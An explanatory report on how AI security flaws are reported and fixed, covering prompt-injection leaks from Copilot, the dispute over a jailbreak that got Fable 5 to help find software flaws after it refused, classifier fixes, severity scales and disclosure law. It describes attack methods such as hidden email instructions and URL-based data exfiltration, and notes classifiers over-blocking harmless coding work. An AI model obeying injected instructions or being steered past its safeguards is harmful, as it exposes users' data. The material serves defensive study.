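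Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks such as handling email and making bank payments. It completed 77% of the tasks with this guarantee, compared with 84% for the same kind of assistant without a defence, a relative drop of about a twelfth. The loss is greater for some kinds of work. If a user says "do whatever my manager's email asks", the privileged model cannot write the program in advance, because the steps depend on the untrusted text. Someone also has to write the policies, and users who see many approval requests may start accepting them without reading them.

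CaMeL would probably have stopped EchoLeak only if its designers had treated displaying an answer as a way of sending data, which was easy to miss. The leaks through images and fonts happened because displaying something could make the browser contact an outside server. Developers who know the general cause can produce a sound design, but they still need detailed reports of particular leaks to know which actions its policy must cover.

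According to Rehberger, Google and OpenAI use a simpler defense against data theft. Before their assistants open a web address on their own, they check the company's search index to see whether the address is already public. An address containing stolen data is normally new, so the check blocks it. An attacker could still leak small amounts of data by publishing 26 pages, one for each letter, and having the assistant open them in an order that spells out a password. Even so, Rehberger considers the check worth adopting because it limits large-scale theft, and he doesn't think Copilot had a similar one when he wrote.

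### Whether anyone can solve it

David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection the way parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. Rehberger likewise says that it has no deterministic fix. Gruss, who was somewhat more hopeful, told Goldman that a long-term solution would require fundamentally redesigning either the models, so that they distinguish instructions from data, or the applications around them. CaMeL suggests that redesigning the applications can work for many tasks. It keeps untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions, but it doesn't teach a model to distinguish instructions from data.

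Microsoft's statements about EchoLeak were narrower. It told Goldman that it had updated its products and was adding "defense-in-depth measures", meaning several layers of protection in case one fails. The advisory's claim of full mitigation may well be true of the chain that Aim reported, but a customer could easily take it to mean that strangers' emails can no longer control Copilot. The ReLeak attacks showed that they still could. One more sentence in the advisory, explaining that the model still reads outside text and instructions together, would have prevented that misunderstanding without helping attackers, who already knew. It would also have helped customers act on David C's advice that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use of a language model.

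## The Claude Fable 5 suspension: a dispute over why the requests worked

Security specialists broadly agree on why Copilot obeys instructions hidden in an email, but in June 2026 the US government, Anthropic and an outside expert disagreed about whether the safeguards on Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, had failed at all. Researchers at Amazon had got the model to find flaws in software after it first refused. The government restricted the model within days, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone. How serious the finding was, and what Anthropic should have done about it, depended on why the researchers' requests had worked.

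### From release to suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share a model that finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 was intended for the public, so Anthropic added safety classifiers to block dangerous cybersecurity requests.

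On the evening of 11 June, Amazon shared its report with administration officials. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. On 12 June officials spent hours urging Anthropic to withdraw the model, and at 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, they gave it 90 minutes. An export control order came at 5:21 p.m., barring foreign nationals from both models, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check nationality, so it suspended both models for all users. Willison (2026), who ran a script to monitor his access, lost it at 9:59 p.m.

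The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. During those three weeks, the three sides had quite different information about Amazon's report:

| Date | Government | Anthropic | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Advance notice of the release | Results of its own and outside testing | The launch announcement |
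| 11 June | Amazon's report | Unclear | Nothing |
| 12 June | Amazon's report | A report it believed to be the same one | Anthropic's brief description |
| 15 June | No known change | No known change | A fuller description by an outside expert |
| 30 June | Tests of the old and new safeguards | A review with Amazon and the government | News that the model had also shown how to exploit one flaw |

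Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the night of the order, said that the letter gave no specifics and that officials had offered only "verbal evidence". The first version, which Willison copied, said Anthropic had reviewed "the report". Anthropic later changed this to a report that it believed was the basis of the order, so it was apparently not certain that it was responding to the right evidence. Officials may also have had information that nobody else did. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, relays a report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group was already using the technique, but the evidence for this is unknown, and Anthropic said officials never raised it.

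The public description also changed. On 12 June Anthropic mentioned only a few minor, already known flaws. On 30 June it added that in one case the model had written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Between those dates, the outside expert had described scripts for testing repairs. The scripts and the exploit code could be the same thing, because a script that checks a repair often has to trigger the flaw in the unrepaired code. But most people would find an exploit much more alarming than a test, and the public could not see the code to judge which description fit.

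### Three explanations of the same requests

Officials never published a technical explanation. Nolan reports that White House adviser David Sacks said a highly credible partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. This suggests officials thought the safeguards had failed to recognise a forbidden task when someone asked for it in a different way. If so, people might be able to disguise other forbidden tasks just as easily, which would be serious in a model this capable.

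The outside expert was Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for vulnerability disclosure and runs the company Luta Security. Anthropic had given her the report. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that Amazon's researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. Fable 5 refused to look for security problems but agreed to repair the code. The researchers then turned its output into test scripts, by hand and in several steps. Moussouris argues that the requests worked because they were ordinary defensive ones. A model that can repair a flaw must be able to find it, so Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model worse at defence.

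Anthropic's explanation fell somewhere in between. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It had made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In its view, Amazon's technique got only requests within that margin past the classifiers. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration.

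| Explanation | Why the requests worked | Severity | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials (implied) | The safeguards missed a forbidden task in disguise | High, because other disguises may work | Repair the safeguards or withdraw the model |
| Moussouris | The task was legitimate, and repairing code requires finding flaws | None | None, because blocking the task harms defenders |
| Anthropic | The task was low-risk, and Anthropic blocked it only as a precaution | Minor | Adjust the classifier |

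The comparison with weaker models supports Anthropic's claim that what Amazon's researchers obtained was widely available, but it doesn't show what the same technique could have produced with harder code. Moussouris's explanation gives some reason to worry about that. If a model has to find a flaw to repair it, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws may reveal ones that no other model can find when asked to repair the code that contains them. Anthropic wants to keep such discoveries from attackers.

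Someone could test the explanations by trying the technique on code with very obscure flaws and on plainly offensive tasks. If it worked on the offensive tasks, the officials would be right that the safeguards were easy to fool. If it worked only on the obscure flaws, Moussouris would be right about the cause but perhaps wrong that it was harmless. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but its post does not describe such a test. A rule requiring Amazon to explain why its requests worked might have prompted this test before the government acted.

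### Who had an interest in which explanation

Anthropic clearly stood to benefit if the finding was minor, and it chose Moussouris, the outside expert who saw the report. She told The Atlantic, as quoted by Willison, that Anthropic was not paying her. But she had strong views about export controls, having spent years renegotiating an international agreement whose wording had accidentally covered vulnerability disclosure.

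About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that other commercial and open models could reproduce the results, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. But Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report, so the letter is better evidence of how defenders use these models than of what Amazon found.

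Officials had to justify an unprecedented order, and the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models. Sacks denied that the dispute and the order were connected. Senator Mark Warner, who supports some controls on AI exports, questioned whether security concerns had motivated this order. Kahn (2026) notes in Fortune that an unnamed official dismissed Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", which is irrelevant to whether her explanation was correct.

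Amazon's interest is harder to judge. It is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Claude through its cloud service, so the suspension went against its financial interests, which gives its warning some weight. But it also develops competing models.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre, was the closest to a neutral judge in the dispute. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI's praise for the old safeguards is notable because the centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which had issued the order, but this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view.

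### What blocking 99% of attempts means

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user, and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic says the classifier stops the "specific technique" in over 99% of cases.

That is good evidence that repeating Amazon's method unchanged will rarely work. It is much weaker evidence about variants, because Anthropic did not say how many attempts it made, how much they differed, or whether anyone tried to get around the new classifier. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says that CAISI verified the figure, but Anthropic says only that CAISI tested the safeguards.

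Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The real risk is probably lower. Repeated attempts resemble one another, monitoring may catch someone who keeps trying, and Anthropic says that what still gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

At the end of July, FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, provided better evidence of Fable 5's general robustness. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it measured how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 cost less than $300, but the testers could not reliably break Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that serious jailbreaks of Fable 5 were hard to find,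 but it does not show whether close variants of Amazon's technique still worked.

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, as Moussouris had predicted. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that the classifier most hurts organisations that will never qualify for Mythos and now get help from a weaker model instead. Anthropic's own list of uses, published after the relaunch, classes repairing simple or known vulnerabilities as benign, and the classifiers are not supposed to block it. But if Moussouris described the report accurately, much of what the new classifier targets is work of this kind.

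The safeguards probably block fewer harmless requests now. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers the new model's safeguards as strong as the previous model's. If Anthropic is right, many of the earlier blocks were unnecessary.

### Blocking a family of attacks from one example

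*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) gives a clearer idea of how far such a fix can reach. It tested whether a developer who had seen one example of a jailbreak could block the whole family. The experiment used six known jailbreak strategies against three language models, each with a classifier that checked incoming requests.

For each strategy, the researchers showed a successful attack to another language model, which summarised the approach and then wrote imitations aimed at other harmful requests. They made 1,000 such attempts per strategy and trained the classifier on the results, together with ordinary requests. They then tested it on new attacks that used the same strategies and on variants kept out of the training data, such as ones that added a further disguise or encoded the request differently.

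| Test | Fall in attack success | Of 1,000 attacks that used to work, number that still would |
|---|---|---|
| Same strategies | 99.6% | 4 |
| Unseen variants | 93.6% | 64 |

When Peng and colleagues trained the classifier on the original examples alone, 12% of attacks across both tests succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when they used all the imitations. They also tried filters that look for patterns in the text. These worked well against the same strategies but lost much more of their effect against variants, as one would expect, since they depend on wording.

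Fixing these jailbreaks did not require knowing why they worked. The closest thing to an explanation was the automatic summary, which described how an attack was built but not why it worked. This is the best evidence in these cases that a developer can fix a problem, including many of its variants, without finding the cause. Fixing a problem this way also takes far less time than studying a model's internals.

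However, real variants might be harder to stop. The researchers chose theirs in advance, so nobody adjusted an attack after seeing what the new classifier blocked. Peng and colleagues accept that attackers who know about the method may find ways around it, and adaptive tests by Nasr's team a year later suggest many would. The approach also depends on the developer noticing new attacks quickly, and it is a poor defence if a single harmful answer could do great damage.

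Anthropic has made progress on detecting attacks. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude judge the safety of each conversation right after it responds. On Fable 5, this method flagged 94% of the high-priority conversations that a stronger classifier had picked out, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Since June it has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed, and Anthropic has used it to improve its other classifiers.

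In 2024, Peng and colleagues found that their best classifier refused hardly any more harmless requests than before, but a similar fix for Fable 5 would probably refuse more. They tested the classifier on a public collection of chatbot requests that had been filtered for inappropriate content, and few of those requests would have looked like an attack. Amazon's requests looked like everyday programming, so a classifier trained on imitations of them could easily learn to block everyday programming. Training on examples can replace an explanation only when people already agree that the examples are harmful. In June they did not agree, and the disagreement was largely about why the requests worked.

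### Rating severity without the cause

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of a common way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. Software security has the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. After the relaunch, Anthropic published an early draft of a similar scale for jailbreaks, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

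Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes: how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many offensive tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could obtain it. The total gives a level from CJS-0 to CJS-4, and Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If attackers gain nothing new, scoring stops at CJS-0. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives the examples of a public prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, which rates CJS-4, and a database attack found in common tutorials, which rates CJS-0.

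None of the axes measures why a jailbreak works, but the cause can still affect the rating. Assessors may raise the calculated level, though not lower it, and one reason to raise it is that the jailbreak exploits a "fundamental capability" that would take a long time to patch. Moussouris thought the Amazon finding harmless partly because the ability to repair code is essential and nobody can remove it, but on this scale that is a reason to rate the finding higher. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models would presumably have ended the scoring at CJS-0 before assessors considered raising the level, but an official who believed the technique could reach Mythos-level abilities would have continued scoring.

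Knowing the cause would also make the second axis easier to score. An assessor who understands why the technique works can predict where else it should work and test those cases first, instead of having to try it on one task after another.

The fourth axis, discoverability, could discourage publication. A technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores 0, while a public one gets the full score. Publishing an explanation could therefore raise the jailbreak's rating if the explanation reveals the method. In the Amazon case it would have, because anyone who learns that the model treated repair as a legitimate task also learns what to ask for.

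A rating can also change while the mechanism stays the same. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a widely used logging program that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been rated severe. The same behaviour today rates CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw. Fable 5 may already have lost parts of its advantage in a similar way. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that an open-weight Chinese model could build complete exploits by itself, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Moussouris had predicted in June that many foreign and open-weight models would match Fable and Mythos within months. A jailbreak that makes Fable 5 do only what GLM-5.3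 can do would now score lower than it would have in June.

Four days before Anthropic outlined its criteria, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, had proposed four axes of its own. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) overlaps with Anthropic's draft on most points:

| What assessors would judge | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| Danger beyond what is already available | Capability gain | Unlocks |
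| Range of requests it works on | Breadth, within cybersecurity | Universality, within and across fields |
| Effort needed to turn it into an attack | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis |
| How many people can obtain or reproduce it | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| Whether it works in long conversations and on agents | No separate axis | Depth |
| Cause | Only as a reason to raise the level | Not included |

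CNAS says some jailbreaks will always exist because models learn the boundary between allowed and forbidden requests from examples and never learn it perfectly. This general explanation is probably true, but it doesn't help anyone choose between the three explanations from June.

The process CNAS proposes would help more. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive new reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, try them on models from different developers, and decide how to disclose them safely. Testing variants would have addressed the main question Anthropic's comparison left open. The assessors would also have had less at stake than Anthropic, though the government was also a party to the dispute in June.

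Resilient Cyber also doubts that developers should own a scale that rates their own products. Its author prefers a broader scoring project at OWASP, a software security nonprofit, but is a founding member of that project. The article makes a useful comparison with CVSS, which government agencies used for years to decide what to patch first, even though it doesn't account for how an organisation uses the software. Anthropic's four axes similarly don't distinguish between a jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot and the same jailbreak of an agent that can change a company's live systems, though the second is much more dangerous.

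In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, proposed its own rating system, similar to CVSS. According to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, it grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match the first three axes of Anthropic's draft and again do not include the cause.

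## What AI flaw reports must contain in 2026, and what a requirement could add

The severity scales that developers and policy groups proposed in 2026 give little or no weight to the cause of a jailbreak, as do most AI reporting forms and laws. Some European rules mention a root cause, but they apply to serious incidents, and the analysis goes to officials instead of the public.

### What reporting forms collect

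Someone who finds a flaw in an AI system can choose among at least a dozen places to report it. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 of these systems, which belong to developers, security organisations and public databases. They use "flaw" broadly, so that it covers accidental safety failures as well as vulnerabilities. These are some of the forms, along with the one they designed themselves:

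| Form | Required fields | All fields | Kinds of information collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, on the bounty platform Bugcrowd | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Anthropic, on the bounty platform HackerOne | 5 | 9–20 | 10 |
| Google's AI bounty programme | 8–9 | 10–12 | 12 |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | 13 |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | 18–20 | 28–45 | 17 |
| MITRE's form for attacks on AI | 15 | 53 | 19 |
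| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | 22 |

A longer form doesn't necessarily collect much more information. CERT/CC's form has at least 23 fields and OpenAI's has seven, but CERT/CC's covers only two more kinds of information.

The comparison sorts the fields into about 30 kinds of information, one of which is the underlying technical cause. Its examples of causes are misconfigurations, design flaws and coding errors, which are typical of ordinary software. A finder could easily put "the browser trusted a service that fetches outside addresses" under this heading. The false sinks that made models stop repeating a word would be harder to fit, because nobody designed or coded them.

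Between June and August 2025 the researchers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Finders wanted short forms and warned that long ones would put people off, while developers wanted enough detail to reproduce the problem, including the model's version and whether the finder had used the website, the programming interface or another company's product. Most forms collect only the model's name. When a flaw affects several developers, the finder has to fill in a separate form for each, because developers rarely share reports.

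FLARE-AI is meant to satisfy both groups. It starts with a few yes-or-no questions, shows only the fields relevant to the answers, and can send the finished report to several recipients at once. These features put into practice much of what *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) called for. Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes.

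FLARE-AI's six required items do not include the flaw's cause. The form does have a section on "responsible factors", such as the training data or the developer's hidden instructions, but academic researchers objected that outsiders often can't know these things about a closed system. They suggested making the section optional and telling finders to give their best assessment. Security researchers wanted an "unknown" option for difficult fields, but not one so convenient that people would choose it without thinking.

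Leaving out the cause can lose information that the finder already has. The sample report in the FLARE-AI paper describes the 2024 attack that copied the final layer of two OpenAI models. It lists the features of the service that made the attack possible and names the mathematical technique, but it doesn't explain that the model's last step is linear, which is why the scores reveal the hidden size. The attack's discoverers knew this and could have explained it in one more sentence. A specialist could work out the cause from the technique, but another developer's security team might not, and might then block one combination of settings without seeing what else would expose the same information.

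Knowing the cause would also help identify duplicate reports. Security researchers told Longpre and colleagues that reports with slightly different prompts could flood the system, and suggested grouping reports by similarity of meaning. That would catch many repeats, but it could also group similar attacks whose causes differ, as those of EchoLeak and SearchLeak partly did, and separate attacks that look quite different but share a cause.

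### Who accepts reports, and on what terms

A developer can use an explanation only if someone there reads it. More than a third of the 264 AI vendors that Piao and colleagues surveyed had no disclosure policy, and only 48 had policies that mentioned AI vulnerabilities. Among policies that addressed particular kinds of AI flaw, 90% accepted reports of model extraction and 71% accepted prompt injection, but only 27% accepted jailbreaks, whose cause is often the hardest to establish.

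Google's disclosure programme accepts some prompt attacks, but Google relies on reporting buttons inside its products for harmful content. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, report Google's reasoning that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", for which a disclosure programme is the wrong tool. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

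Both sides have a point, since Peng's team blocked most variants without removing the cause, and removing it may well take years of research. That seems a better reason to collect explanations than to turn them away. Google's buttons let a user mark an answer as unsafe but not describe the method that produced it, and the user gets no acknowledgement. Email doesn't guarantee a reply either. Barton-Cooper wrote to SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response.

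OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that elicit help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Anthropic's terms forbid them to disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones) outside of the Program without express consent". OpenAI's terms are at least as broad: "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." "Findings" presumably includes an explanation of why the attack worked, even one without a prompt. If a database or journal required finders to publish the cause, participants in these programmes would need the developer's permission to comply.

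It is also unclear whether participants may warn another developer if its model has the same vulnerability. Knowing the cause often makes it possible to identify which other developers need to know, as it did with glitch tokens, but a finder bound by one of these agreements might not be allowed to tell them.

Some secrecy is justified, since publishing a working jailbreak for weapons instructions before the developer has fixed it would be reckless. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the current agreements go further and mostly protect developers' reputations. That is probably true of a permanent ban on discussing resolved flaws, although a developer could answer that "resolved" often means one route is blocked and others are still open. In that case, it would make more sense to end the ban once someone has tested variants of the attack.

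Anthropic already has a more open programme for cyber jailbreaks, which it set up after the Fable 5 suspension. The programme pays nothing but requires no NDA. Finders may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, arguing that jailbreaks involving biological weapons are hardly less serious.

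In August 2026 Gleave and Barton-Cooper proposed extending this approach. NDAs would cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but finders could describe their work "at a high level" after a fix or a set period, and could tell governments and other affected developers. In the longer term, an independent clearinghouse would receive reports, grade them by a common standard, notify every affected developer at once, manage the embargo and publish figures on how long fixes take. Both writers have a stake, since Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper has had his own reports ignored. But the NDA passages they quote support their main complaint regardless.

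The proposal doesn't require an explanation, and it leaves open whether a high-level description may include the cause. Stating the cause would have been harmless for EchoLeak, but it would have revealed most of Amazon's technique for Fable 5. A clearinghouse would have to decide case by case whether to include the cause, and it would need to understand the cause to do so.

### What the law requires

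Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of hardware and software on the European market have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are already exploiting, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. The Act's official text sets different requirements for each. For an exploited vulnerability, the manufacturer must give its general nature within 72 hours. Within 14 days of a fix becoming available, it must add a description, the severity and impact, details of the fix and anything it knows about the attackers, but it doesn't have to identify the cause.

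For a severe incident, the final report must include the "type of threat or root cause" that probably triggered it. So a manufacturer may have to explain more about an incident than about the vulnerability behind it. But because of the "or", the manufacturer can give only a category, much as under the CVE rule, and it doesn't have to be certain that its answer is correct.

The closest thing to a duty to explain is in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the code or in other ways, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since August 2026. The code, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers that sign it to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The first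 report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and need not give a cause. The final report is due within 60 days after the developer resolves the incident and must contain "a root cause analysis".

The code sensibly requires developers to report to the best of their knowledge and record which information they don't yet have. They must send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident. A developer therefore can't delay its first report by claiming to need more time for research, and officials can see which answers are still missing.

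However, a "root cause" under the code is broader and less detailed than a mechanism. The analysis must describe the model's harmful outputs and the factors that contributed to them, including the user's inputs and any safeguards that failed. A developer could probably comply by naming the prompt and the classifier that missed it. For the repeated-word attack on ChatGPT, this would mean reporting that someone asked for endless repetition and that no filter stopped the request. OpenAI knew both facts as soon as it read the researchers' draft, and it would not have to explain why repetition disrupted the model. The duty also applies only after a serious incident, so a developer doesn't have to produce an analysis of a jailbreak that researchers have found but nobody has used to cause harm.

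American state laws require less. California's SB 53, in CounselStack's copy, provides for incident reports with four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and "a short and plain statement" describing it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, lists the same four items, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting*. Neither list includes a cause. New York gives developers 72 hours to report, while *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* puts California's limit at 15 days. Few developers could explain a new failure in three days, so a short description is a reasonable first step. But New York doesn't require developers to amend a report when they learn more; it only allows them to. There is no equivalent federal duty, though New York's law would let developers follow a federal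 reporting rule instead if one at least as strict were adopted.

| Rule | What triggers a report | What the report must include about the cause | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, vulnerabilities | Attackers are exploiting the flaw | Nothing specific | National response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
| Cyber Resilience Act, incidents | A severe security incident | The likely type of threat or root cause | The same |
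| EU code of practice | A serious incident involving the model | A root-cause analysis, in the final report | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| California SB 53 | A critical safety incident | Nothing specific | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | Nothing specific | A state office |

The public sees little of this. New York exempts the reports from its public-records law and will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2028. California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists a yearly report to the legislature from 2027, but LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that the public might not be able to see companies' own reports. The Cyber Resilience Act is more open in one respect, since manufacturers must tell affected users about the flaw or incident and, where necessary, how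 to protect themselves. This gives users what they need to respond, but not enough to judge whether the fix will keep working.

Developers may also have a legal reason to avoid finding the cause. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that if a company documents its model's risks, the record could help people sue it for negligence. A thorough root-cause analysis is such a record. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the "mere act of notification" doesn't increase a manufacturer's liability, which should make companies more willing to report. But it is less clear that this protects them from liability for what the analysis reveals.

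### Explanations that cost nothing to write

Language models can now produce a confident causal explanation of almost anything, which is a serious problem for any rule that requires one. The curl project, which makes data transfer software that many other products use, stopped paying for vulnerability reports at the end of January 2026. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wanted to remove the incentive to submit badly researched reports, many of them produced with AI.

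*Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*, a software maintainer's account of reports he has received, shows why such reports take time to reject. One concerned a program that stores information in users' cookies and signs it with a secret key to prevent tampering. According to the report, an attacker who obtained the key could forge a cookie and run code on the server. Every step of that explanation is correct, but the attacker must first steal a key that the program relies on its operator to protect. Another report described an internal function that failed on malformed text. Its proof of concept called the function directly, skipping the safeguards that normally surround it.

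These reports would have passed a rule requiring a mechanism, and the one with a demonstration would also have passed a rule requiring a proof of concept. The maintainer advises asking for a demonstration of the whole attack under realistic conditions and an explanation of how each precondition could arise. His post gives examples but no figures, so it doesn't show how common such reports are. Rejecting reports just because AI wrote them would also be a mistake, since AI tools found the WordPress flaw and turned neglected PHP bugs into working attacks.

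Invented explanations would be harder to catch in reports about AI models than in reports about ordinary software. A software maintainer can read the code and see that a report's preconditions are unrealistic. If a report claims that a jailbreak works because a long prompt weakens the model's attention to its safety training, there is no comparable code to check, and tracing the model's internals is slow even for its developer. An invented explanation takes seconds to write, so a rule that rewarded explanations without checking them would add to the developer's backlog.

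The best protection is to require predictions. Someone who understands a cause should be able to name a change that will stop the attack and another that won't. Yona and colleagues did this when they predicted that a sequence of different tokens would disrupt Llama 2 just as repetition did. Suppose a recipient picks five changes and asks the finder whether each will stop the attack, and suppose someone without any real understanding would be right half the time. The chance of getting all five right by luck is

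1/2⁵ ≈ 3%

The recipient has to choose the changes, because otherwise a finder could try hundreds in private and report only those that gave the right result. This check takes much less work than examining the model's internals, and an outsider can take part without access to the weights.

### Five possible requirements

A rule could apply to the finder, the developer or both. These five options range from the present situation for most finders to a system that doesn't yet exist, and some of them could work together:

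| Requirement | Who could enforce it | Main cost | How people could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Nobody has to | Each recipient has to work out the cause alone | Developers can call a blocked prompt a fix |
| A class label | CVE Program, databases, bounty platforms | A few minutes per report | Choose a label that fits almost anything |
| The cause, or a statement that it is unknown | Journals and databases for finders, regulators for developers | From one sentence to months of research | Always answer "unknown", or present a guess as fact |
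| Evidence of which variants the fix was tested against | A coordinator or government testing centre | Skilled testing after each fix | Test easy variants, or hide the number of attempts |
| Full detail to a coordinator and a summary for the public | A clearinghouse with support from contracts or law | Expert staff and secure storage | Write a summary too vague to be useful |

Many finders explain their attacks without being required to, because they want credit or, like Aim Security, have a product to sell. A requirement would change little for them. It would matter more for developers, who usually know more than finders but have fewer reasons to volunteer an explanation. Microsoft's advisory on EchoLeak, for example, was brief.

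A **class label** would be the easiest requirement to enforce, because software can automatically reject a report that leaves the field empty. Checking whether the label is right is harder, especially for a hosted model. Labels would help sort reports and send them to the right team, which is how FLARE-AI uses its categories, but they would do little to show whether a fix will hold.

A rule could require each report to give the cause of the flaw or state that it is unknown. Without the second option, the 2013 paper on adversarial examples and CERT/CC's note on the two jailbreaks could not have come out when they did. The CVE rules and the EU code already make similar allowances. A conference could enforce the rule the way many now require an ethics statement, but nobody could enforce it against someone who posts a jailbreak on social media.

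Accepting "unknown" as an answer has an obvious weakness, because it is always the easiest answer and may also be the safest for a developer worried about lawsuits. A finder without access to the weights should probably be able to answer "unknown" without elaborating, but a regulator could reasonably ask a developer what it tried and when it will look again. It would also help if reports separated tested causes from suspected ones, as Nasr and colleagues did with their guesses about ChatGPT.

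**Evidence about variants.** This requirement would fall mainly on the developer, who decides when a fix is ready. It asks directly whether the fix holds, which is the main reason most people want to know the cause, and a developer can meet it without understanding the mechanism. The evidence would have to include the number of attempts. If a tester tries *n* variants at random and none succeeds, the true success rate could still, at the usual 95% confidence level, be as high as

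1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

That is 14% with 20 attempts and 3% with 100. A claim of 99% protection, like Anthropic's for Fable 5, would need about 300 attempts.

Attackers don't choose variants at random, so the real risk could be higher than this formula suggests, and an adaptive test would be better. A developer that picks its own variants can pick easy ones, or train the fix on the same examples it later uses as a test. A coordinator could prevent this by keeping some variants secret until the fix is finished. A detailed public list of the tested variants would show attackers which ones the developer didn't test, so the coordinator could keep the list and publish only the general types and the numbers.

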